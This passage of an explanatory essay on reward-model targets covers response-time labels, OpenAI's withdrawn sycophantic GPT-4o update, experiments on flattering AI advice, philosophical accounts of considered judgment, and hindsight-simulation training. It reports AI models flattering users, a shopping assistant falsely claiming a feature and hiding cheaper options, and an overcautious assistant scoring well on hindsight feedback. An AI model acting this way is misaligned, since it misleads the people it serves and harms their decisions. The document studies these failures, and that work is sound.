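3. Training adjusts the reward model to make this ranking as probable as possible.

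The probability comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of picks from the items that remain, and the chance of picking item i next is

e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all remaining items j)

Suppose a rater answers three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. If the reward model predicts gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the probability of the observed ranking by speed is about 0.50 × 0.51 × 0.62, or 0.16. If it predicts a gap of 1.0 for all three, the probability is 0.09. Training therefore favors larger gaps for faster answers. The dummy item pushes the gaps above zero, so the reward model still learns which reply the rater chose. When a group contains a single comparison, the formula reduces to e^s / (e^s + 1), where s is the predicted gap. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can include labels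 that have no recorded time.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters whose preferences and response times they controlled. It matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61 to 83% as much data. Performance fell when they shuffled the response times, so the times contributed information.

The results with real raters were worse. Response times performed poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this was because the workers also had to rate several aspects of each reply and justify their choices, which obscured how long the choice itself took. Ranking the comparisons by how much four raters agreed worked better. It raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and matched the ordinary score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Asking raters whether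 their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Response time is therefore unproven for comparisons of text, although a simpler labeling screen might give better results. A rater may also answer quickly because they stopped reading. Even a perfect measure of strength would only show how strongly the rater felt at that moment. If raters take one second to pick the praise for the café plan and ten seconds to pick the objections, the method will assign a larger score gap when they pick the praise. That is an improvement if the first reaction is the right target, but otherwise it enlarges the reward model's error.

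### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how quick approval can mislead a developer during both training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains each update on reward signals from several sources, whose weights shape how the model behaves. OpenAI believed that this update's new signal from users' thumbs ratings, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the primary signal that limited sycophancy.

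User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable replies.

Before release, the model did well on evaluation datasets covering subjects such as math, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that tracked a small number of users' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and those users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend significant time with each model before launch, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy.

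OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call."

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

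The A/B test was a poor check on the new training signal because both measured whether users liked a reply at the time. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. The testers' doubts were more informative. "Slightly off" is hardly a reasoned judgment either, but the testers had talked to the model at length and knew the written guidelines for its behavior. Their impressions drew on many replies, while a thumbs-up rates a single reply.

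OpenAI promised that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could block future launches even if the A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its earlier statement, OpenAI had promised to adjust its training to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to let users choose among several default personalities. Most of these promises concern checks and user control. The promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction would change the target itself, but OpenAI did not say how it would measure satisfaction over the long term.

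The two accounts don't establish what caused the sycophancy. In the later one, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and adds that users' saved memories made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. OpenAI also doesn't say what its primary reward signal consisted of, so that signal may have included quick judgments too, perhaps from paid raters. We therefore can't tell from the incident whether training on considered judgments would have prevented the problem.

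### What people think of advice that flatters them

Experiments can isolate the effect of flattery because the researchers decide who receives it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,604 people. The 2026 version in *Science* adds a third, for a total of 2,405 participants.

On average, the 11 AI models that the researchers tested endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one example from the study, reproduced by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was okay to leave their trash hanging on a tree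 in a park that had no trash cans. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from such posts. They then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the community that they were wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on participants'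 answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Intention to return for advice | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI source | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

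Participants rated the sycophantic replies more highly and trusted their source more, but were less willing to apologize or change their behavior after reading them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. A warmer style did not significantly change these effects on people's judgment. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

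Cheng and colleagues also report that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective," "fair" or "honest." This is a problem for any plan to fix quick labels by asking raters about honesty separately, because a rater who has just been told they did nothing wrong may sincerely rate the reply as completely honest. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so the text gave readers little sign that anything was missing.

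The experiment on the source of the advice partly replicates the earlier one, since the same team gave the same machine-like replies to new participants and found similar effects. The results also fit the finding in *Who's in Charge?* that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations that could disempower them.

The evidence has some gaps. The researchers compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers often took "neutral" replies as endorsement. So part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them overconfident. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. All participants lived in the United States, and apart from the messages, the researchers measured what people said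 they would do, not what they did.

The most important gap for choosing a target is that participants didn't rate the replies again after a week, or after hearing the other side of the story. The experiments show that immediate ratings reward advice that makes people less willing to make amends, but not that the same people would have rated the advice differently on reflection. Some of the harm also falls on the person who never gets an apology, who has no say in the rating however long the user takes to give it.

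### When a quick judgment is enough

The evidence suggests three questions to ask about any kind of comparison before taking quick judgments as the target for it:

1. Does the value of the reply lie in the reaction itself? A joke has done its job once the reader laughs, but medical advice hasn't done its job just because the reader feels reassured.
2. Can the rater see everything that matters? The relevant facts have to be on the screen or already in the rater's head.
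3. Does little depend on what happens later? If the user will act on the reply or live with the result, the first reaction comes too early to settle how good the reply was.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, giving raters more time is unlikely to improve their labels and may make them worse, especially if they have to spend that time thinking up reasons. If any answer is no, quick judgments can still serve as evidence about the target, but the developer needs to check how well they predict it.

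| What the rater compares | Is the reaction itself the point? | Can the rater see everything that matters? | Does little depend on later events? | Is a quick judgment enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two limericks about a goldfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A warm and a neutral greeting | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one conversation | Usually |
| Two posters to hang at home | Partly | Yes | No, the owner will see it every day | Only as evidence |
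| Two answers with web links | No | Only after clicking the links | No, if the user relies on them | No |
| Praise and objections for the café plan | No | No, the rent is missing | No, the owner may sign a lease | No |
| Two pieces of advice about a quarrel | No | No, the rater has heard one side | No | No |

Some of these answers depend on how the developer sets up the task. If the rent figures appeared next to the café plan, a rater could see more of what matters but still wouldn't know how the plan would turn out. Developers can address this by showing raters the real or simulated results before they answer, as in hindsight training.

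It also matters whose reaction the developer collects. If a joke's value lies in making users laugh, a contractor's amusement is only evidence that users would be amused. That evidence may be weak if the contractor is much older than the users or has already read dozens of jokes that day. For judgments like this, real users' ratings are better than paid raters', even though users are less careful.

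The greeting is a less certain case because a rater compares two greetings once, but the trained model may repeat the winning style in every conversation. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time." A compliment that pleases a new user can annoy them by the hundredth time, and someone who is told that every idea is excellent may lose the ability to tell which ones are. The question about later events therefore has to cover repeated use of the style as well as the single reply. For tone, a developer could still ask for a first reaction, but from people who have used the model for a month.

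## Using considered judgments as the target

Someone reading advice about a lease or a quarrel can't yet know what would happen if they followed it, so their first reaction is a poor basis for judging it. The usual alternative is to train on considered judgments, but a person may answer differently after a week's thought than after an hour's, or when given different facts. Philosophers have argued about which conditions matter and why anyone should defer to judgments made under those conditions. Their arguments affect practical choices, such as what to show a rater and how to word the question.

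### Rawls's considered judgments

According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, the political philosopher John Rawls's method begins with a person discarding moral judgments that change over time, that they have little confidence in, or that they formed while distraught or in other circumstances that give an obvious reason to suspect error. The remaining judgments are their considered judgments. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes considered judgments as those made under idealized circumstances and without errors. This is a higher standard, because a calm and confident person can still be wrong.

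The person then looks for general principles that would explain these judgments. Where they conflict, the person revises the principles or the judgments until the two agree, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

Suppose the café owner believes that people should be encouraging about a first draft, but then remembers being furious with a friend who praised a flat without mentioning the damp. The owner resolves this conflict by narrowing the principle so that people should encourage others about faults they can fix later and warn them about faults they can't. The new principle favors the reply with the objections, because nobody can change the rent after signing the lease.

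Rawls did not assume that anyone would finish this process, or that it has only one possible endpoint. Another owner with the same belief and memory might decide that the friend had been kind after all. A developer may therefore find more than one considered judgment on the same comparison.

A developer can easily apply Rawls's first step to labels by dropping those that raters gave while unsure or upset. But this filter adds no information, so it would keep the labels of a calm rater who confidently picks the praise every time without noticing the missing rent.

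### Railton's informed adviser

Information can change what people want, often for the better. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who no longer wants the liquid in a glass once he learns it is poison. In another example, someone wants to see a man hanged until they learn that he is the defense attorney, not the accused.

This suggests that what is good for a person is whatever they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. But a fully informed person has different needs. In a post on the forum LessWrong, updated in 2013, crazy88 and a co-author point out that someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times, although a fully informed version of them would not want to, because they would already know the times.

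The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by making the informed self an adviser. In his definition, quoted by Shemmer (2011) in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation while "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. The informed self already knows the session times but would want the actual self to look them up.

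The same distinction matters in labeling, because extra information can make a rater a worse judge of what an uninformed user needs. If a developer gives raters the local rent figures and asks which café reply they prefer, the raters learn nothing new from the objections and may choose the praise because it reads better. The developer should instead ask which reply they would want the owner to receive, given what the owner knows.

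### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable because some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, and some experiences rule out others. In one of his examples, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what another one would have been like as their first. No single person could therefore have all the experience needed to compare every possible life.

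*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) raised a similar problem about choices that change what a person is like. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) describes someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness." Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

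One proposed solution is to have the adviser live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects, in crazy88 and the co-author's summary, that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the adviser insane. Even a sane adviser, having known far better lives, might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, just as people might think about their own lives after an accident that left them with severe mental damage.

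Rosati also argued that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about. The adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless remark hurts a friend. If the actual person lacks empathy, they may see no reason to do what an empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares this to expecting someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it.

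Shemmer asks what standards the adviser should apply. Suppose the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and now wants the actual self to convert too. Is conversion good for the actual self? Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote the other person's good, which the definition was supposed to explain. Shemmer instead proposes, as a minimum requirement, that someone the actual person has good reason to trust must be able, at least in principle, to see why the advice makes sense.

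### How much of this matters for labels

These objections are strongest against an adviser who knows everything. Norlin points out that they don't apply if "full information" means everything the person is capable of knowing. He also thinks Rosati shows only that imagining an all-knowing adviser leads to difficult problems, not that such an adviser is impossible. In a passage Shemmer quotes, Rosati allows that the informed standpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to Rosati's complaint that the adviser judges from a person's current motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to become. He argues that those motives already include the person's ideals.

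A developer can also accept a lower standard than a philosopher. crazy88 and the co-author point out that a definition of value has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough. They discuss a method, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that simulates several versions of a person, each with a different history, and lets them vote and bargain. No version has to experience every life, so the method avoids the problems with memory and madness. It also offers a way to settle disagreements between versions of the person at different times. But the simulated versions might look down on the actual person's life.

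Most comparisons don't require anything so ambitious. Learning the rent on one street takes a rater a minute and won't change the café owner's values. The objections become serious again when people ask an assistant whether to have a child or leave a religion, because either choice may change what they later value. On such questions, a developer has little basis for treating the considered judgment of one version of the person as the right answer.

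A milder form of Rosati's worry applies to expert raters. An accountant who has read hundreds of business plans will spot the missing rent at once, but may have forgotten how it feels to show someone a first plan. The accountant's judgment is better informed than the owner's, but less like it. A developer might therefore ask the accountant to find the fault and people more like the owner to judge how to tell the owner about it.

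### Why an informed answer should count for more

The philosopher David Enoch challenged the whole approach in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out the challenge and replies to it. Enoch compares idealizing people to charging a watch's battery. Charging the battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to charge the battery.

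Enoch thinks that people's desires face the same problem. If an option is good for someone *because* they want it, it is unclear what is wrong with the desire they already have. If a better-informed desire is more accurate, it must be tracking something good that exists independently of anyone's desires. Enoch concludes that theories that ground value in desire have no good reason of their own to prefer informed desires, unless they are openly meant to revise our ordinary idea of value.

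Sobel replies that a desire based on a mistake is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it, rather than for the option itself. He compares correcting such desires to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have people clean their palates between flavors, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. These steps only help people taste what each flavor is really like, without assuming a right answer about which one they *should* like. Sobel quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that a person's good was what they would desire if they had a "perfect forecast" of what getting it would be like. Enoch later published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

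For questions of fact, a developer can set this dispute aside. The café budget either includes rent or doesn't, and a rater who checks is more likely to be right. For questions about what someone wants, Sobel's reply is persuasive, but it justifies only part of what people usually mean by reflection. It supports telling raters what a response leaves out and what would probably happen if someone followed it. It gives no reason to prefer a judgment just because the rater spent an hour on it, felt calmer, or could defend it better.

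A useful test of any method for collecting considered judgments is whether it gives raters a more accurate picture of the replies and their effects. If it only changes the raters' mood or standards, the developer needs a different reason to prefer their new judgments.

### Reflection that has to be predicted

A developer can collect *actual* reflection by giving people time and information, then recording what they say. *Hypothetical* reflection is what they would say under conditions that never occurred, such as after a year of study, so someone has to predict it.

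People always stop reflecting at some point. A label collected after someone has spent ten minutes with the rent figures records their judgment under those conditions, and another ten minutes might change it. But the developer can describe the conditions, and other people can repeat them.

Predictions of hypothetical reflection can cover far more cases. The most ambitious proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), which would direct an AI system by what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, and were more the people we wished we were. A comment under the LessWrong post explains how this might work for one person:

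1. The system observes the person and builds a model that predicts their choices.
2. It separates what the person values from what they believe.
3. It replaces the person's false beliefs with its own, more accurate ones.
4. It runs the model again to see what the person would choose.

Suppose someone reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The first step predicts that they will drink it. The second finds that they want water and believe the glass contains it, and the third corrects the belief. The system can then infer that it should bring them water.

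The second step is the difficult one because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, no amount of observation can separate what people want from how they choose. The bleach example seems easy because we already assume that nobody wants to drink bleach. Without a similar assumption about the café owner, the system can't tell whether someone who picks the praise believes the plan is sound or knows that it isn't and wants encouragement anyway. The comment acknowledges that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy and hard to extract coherent advice from.

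A more modest approach is to collect considered judgments on a sample of comparisons and train a model to predict them on the rest. The developer can check the model's predictions against considered judgments held back from training. To check a prediction of what raters would think after a year of study, the developer would need some raters to study for a year. The further the imagined reflection goes beyond what people have actually done, the more the target depends on the developer's assumptions about what raters would conclude.

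### Ways to collect a considered judgment

Each of the usual methods adds something different to a quick judgment, and each can introduce an error that the quick judgment didn't have.

| Method | What it adds | The new error |
|---|---|---|
| More time | A chance to read everything and notice gaps | Tired or bored raters change good answers |
| Fact-checking | Whether the reply's claims are true | Small errors that are easy to check outweigh serious omissions |
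| Written reasons | An argument that other people can examine | Raters favor whatever is easiest to justify |
| Critiques | Faults the rater would have missed | Raters believe in faults that aren't there |
| Debate | A case for each side | The better arguer wins with the worse answer |
| Hindsight | The result of following the reply | Raters reward good luck |

More time helps only if raters use it to look for something. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study would probably have benefited more from an instruction to open every link than from an extra ten minutes.

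Fact-checking is the easiest method to defend, because it replaces a guess with an observation. But raters can check only the claims that a reply makes. Suppose one reply to a user's café idea calls it charming and offers to draft an announcement, while another gives an average rent that is two years out of date. The first reply might contain no false statements, so a rater who counts errors would prefer it. Raters should therefore also check what a reply leaves out, for instance by writing down what the user needs to know before reading either reply.

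Written reasons let a second person see whether a rater noticed the missing rent. They also make it possible to apply Shemmer's requirement that someone trustworthy could see why the advice makes sense. On matters of taste, the poster study is a reason to collect them after the choice. Reasons given then may be rationalizations, but they can still show that a rater misread a reply.

**Critiques** usually come from an AI system that lists the faults in a reply before the rater judges it. Its effect depends on how often the critic is right and how much the rater trusts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided raters are right about 70% of comparisons. The critic is right about 85% of them. Raters who see a correct critique are right 95% of the time, and raters who see a mistaken one are right only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is

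0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.87

That is an overall gain of 17 percentage points, but accuracy falls by 30 points on the comparisons where the critic is wrong. Training can make those comparisons more common, because it rewards the system for replies whose faults the critic misses. If unaided accuracy stays at 70%, the gain disappears once the critic is wrong on about 45% of comparisons.

To test whether critiques help raters, a developer should use comparisons with known answers, randomly assign which raters see a critique, and report the raters' accuracy separately for correct and mistaken critiques. The developer should repeat the test on replies from the newly trained system, because critiques that helped with the old system's mistakes may not help with the new one's.

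**Debate** has two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. It is meant to approximate what the rater would conclude after hearing every good argument and objection, without requiring the rater to think of them all. That works only if exposing a bad argument is easier than making one convincing, which may not be true when only an expert would see the flaw. Debate also gives both systems an incentive to persuade the rater by any means that work, including flattery. It suits questions that have a better and a worse answer, but two systems arguing over which limerick is funnier would mostly be supplying the rater with reasons, which is what seemed to go wrong with the posters.

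In all of these methods, the rater must guess how things will turn out. A rater judging in hindsight knows the outcome, so hindsight is the nearest practical equivalent of Sidgwick's perfect forecast.

### How hindsight simulation works

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary RLHF goes wrong when raters have to predict the consequences of advice, because the advice influences their predictions. A system can get a high rating by making the user's prospects look better than they are. Users then make bad decisions and learn the truth only after they have rated the advice.

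Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here k is the moment the conversation ends, and N is how far ahead we look. At each step t, s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does, and θ is what the user cares about. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so the developer has to estimate it, and there are two ways to do so:

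- The **foresight value** is the utility we would expect if the world were as the *user* believes it to be after the conversation.
- The **hindsight value** is the utility we would expect if the world were as a separate *world model* predicts. A world model is a system that predicts what would happen, and here it is another language model.

Suppose a successful café is worth +1 to the owner, a failed one −1, and not opening 0. The praise convinces the owner that the café has an 80% chance of success, and they open it. The praise's foresight value is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. If the real chance is 20% and the world model predicts this correctly, its hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The objections persuade the owner not to open, which is worth 0 by both measures. The praise therefore ranks first by foresight value but last by hindsight value.

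The simulated outcome must not depend on what the system told the user. If the world model's prompt includes a conversation in which a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the model may predict that an 8K television will arrive, and the rater would then reward the lie. Liang and colleagues suggest preventing this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt. The conversation can still affect what the user buys without changing the product's simulated features.

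They argue that this protects against deception even when the world model is inaccurate, because the system can't make an outcome look better by misdescribing it. That seems right, but the world model's errors can still cause harm. If the model overestimates how well cafés do in general, the system can earn a higher reward by persuading more people to open one.

Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead brings the estimate closer to the truth. When raters see the first N steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two systems is at most

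γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards that vary by at most 1 per step, the limit is 9 for N = 0 (ordinary RLHF), about 3.1 for N = 10, and about 0.05 for N = 50. The proof covers only how much of the future the rater sees, not whether a simulated future is realistic.

### The marketplace experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a simulated shopping assistant. Each customer wants one of ten kinds of product and chooses among three options. The assistant can see each option's price and eight features, some of which may be listed as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask the assistant about them. Each customer has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also want the lowest price.

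The experimenters know every feature, so they can calculate a *true utility* for each decision:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a product that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

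A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, predicted the outcomes and chose which of two stores had given better service. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task. In one condition it chose straight after the conversations, and in the "partial hindsight" condition it was first told whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The researchers used these choices to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

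Training on immediate feedback left customers very satisfied but with the wrong products. For Llama-2-7B trained with a separate reward model, the average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Direct preference optimization gave a similar result, with true utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for partial hindsight. Hindsight still helped when the small model served as its own world model, though true utility was lower, at 0.12. The same pattern held for advice about restaurants and online courses.

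In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set and claimed that it had 8K, though its resolution was unspecified. The model trained with hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person completed one of ten shopping scenarios with one of the two models. Participants asked about the feature they needed or the price, read pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

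| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either model. The second ratings differed by more than a point. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the model with hindsight training but not for the model with ordinary training, so a customer's immediate satisfaction with the latter did not indicate a good purchase.

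The marketplace training also affected results on TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. Average accuracy on the hallucination tasks, which test whether a model makes things up, was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training. The sycophancy scores, where lower is better, were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 in the same order. These differences are much smaller than those in the marketplace, but they suggest that learning not to mislead shoppers may carry over to other tasks.

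### What hindsight can miss

People rated the trained models in this study, but a language model supplied all the feedback for training them. To check this substitute, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to choose between two stores in each of ten scenarios, and the language model agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but ten out of ten would happen about one time in twenty even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. The check is also weak evidence about subjects on which people disagree more than they do about whether a shop assistant was helpful.

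Much of the advice people want has no checkable right answer, unlike advice in the marketplace, where the television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. If the café closes after a year, one owner may call it a disaster and another may call it the best year of their life. Raters who see the outcome know what happened, but they still have to judge how good it was, and that judgment can be quick or considered. The median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes, so the second ratings were quick judgments of an imaginary purchase and don't show how people feel after living with a decision for months.

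Hindsight also usually covers only the option the person chose. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The model trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 option had them, although a $770 option did too. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, learned that it met the requirement, and had no way of knowing about the cheaper one. The model had learned not to make false promises about products, but it could still hide the alternatives. When the researchers gave the simulated customers information about all the options, which they call "oracle hindsight," satisfaction aligned with true utility in the marketplace.

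Oracle hindsight is rarely available outside a simulation. An owner who heeds the objections and never opens the café won't find out whether it would have succeeded. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. An overcautious assistant could therefore do well on hindsight feedback, because people find out when they act on its advice and fail, but not when its caution makes them miss a success. A developer can correct for this by also simulating the rejected option, but that relies more heavily on the world model.

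Finally, good advice can turn out badly. Suppose sound advice leads to a good result 70% of the time and poor advice 40% of the time. If raters see one result for each and always choose the better one, flipping a coin when the results are equal, they choose the sound advice only 65% of the time. Luck is less of a problem than flattery, because it averages out over many labels.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose a risky plan turns out slightly better than a safe one 95% of the time and bankrupts the owner the other 5%. Raters who see one outcome per label will choose the risky plan 95% of the time, which gives it a Bradley–Terry score ln 19, or about 2.94, higher than the safe plan's. The reward model gets no information about how bad the bankruptcies were, because a binary label records only which plan the rater chose. Showing raters a hundred simulated outcomes for each plan,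 including the bankruptcies, would let them weigh the small gains against the risk of ruin.

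## Using stable second-order preferences as the target

Showing the café owner a hundred outcomes corrects what they believe, but they may still want to hear the praise and wish they didn't want to. A developer who takes second-order preferences as the target trains the system to honor that wish. The idea of second-order preferences comes from philosophy and economics, and the writers who developed it disagreed about what such a wish is and how much it should count.

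### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the best-known version in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), using three drug addicts. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, the *unwilling* addict wants to take the drug, also wants not to take it, and hopes the desire to abstain will win. The *wanton* addict has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. The *willing* addict takes the drug and is happy to be moved by the craving. In an essay on Frankfurt, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that even the willing addict lacks free will on this account, because it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the craving.

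Frankfurt distinguished wanting to *have* a desire from wanting to *act* on it, and called the latter a second-order volition. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes Frankfurt's example of a man who wants to know what it is like to crave heroin but may not want the craving to make him take any. Similarly, a novelist might wonder how it feels to enjoy savage reviews without wanting an assistant to write them. Developers should therefore ask people which of their desires they want the assistant to act on, because people asked which desires they would like to have may name ones they are only curious about.

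In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, which is a second-order desire. An addict who wishes he didn't crave his high therefore doesn't value it. Lewis defined a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, by which he meant imagining it as fully and vividly as possible.

The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar idea in *Rational Fools* (1977). He criticized economists for using a single preference ranking to describe a person's choices, welfare and moral views, and suggested that people can also rank whole preference rankings. Someone who enjoys meat can wish they liked vegetarian food more, which places a ranking they don't have above the one they do. Three possible replies to the café owner can be ranked in six ways without ties, and the owner might wish to have any of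 the six. Sen didn't require people to put all the rankings in order, so the owner could be sure that preferring the flattering reply is worst and have no view about the rest.

Some reward-learning papers instead use "second-order preference" to mean a ranking of comparisons by strength, such as "I prefer A to B more than I prefer C to D." Kaufmann and colleagues try to recover this kind of information from response times. This information shows how strongly a rater wants the praise, but not whether the rater is glad to want it.

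### How the target differs from a considered judgment

The unwilling addict may know all about the drug and have thought about it for years, and still want it. He isn't making a mistake that more time or information could correct. If a developer asks him for a considered judgment about what he wants, he can truthfully name the drug.

The two targets can therefore rank the same replies in opposite orders. Suppose one reply to a user's first poem is warm and another is critical. After full reflection, 60% of people still prefer the warm reply, but a third of those wish they preferred the critical one. If nobody who prefers the critical reply wishes they preferred the warm one, only 40% of people endorse a preference for the warm reply. With these invented numbers, the Bradley–Terry gap in favor of warmth is +0.41 for the considered judgments and −0.41 for the second-order preferences.

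People can also form second-order preferences without reflection. Someone may say "I wish I liked opera" because a friend has just come back from one. This is why the target has to be a *stable* second-order preference, and why Lewis's requirement that people understand the options first is sensible. Here the developer asks the actual person what they want to want, rather than relying on the previous section's imaginary ideal advisers, who also had wants about a person's wants.

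### A user with two selves

Most systems learn from what people do rather than from what they wish they did. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, studied a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach.

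In their model, a user looks at a series of items such as posts or videos. An impulsive self reacts to each item, and a long-run self cares about how the visit as a whole turns out. Four numbers describe the situation:

- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the long-run self still has a use for more.
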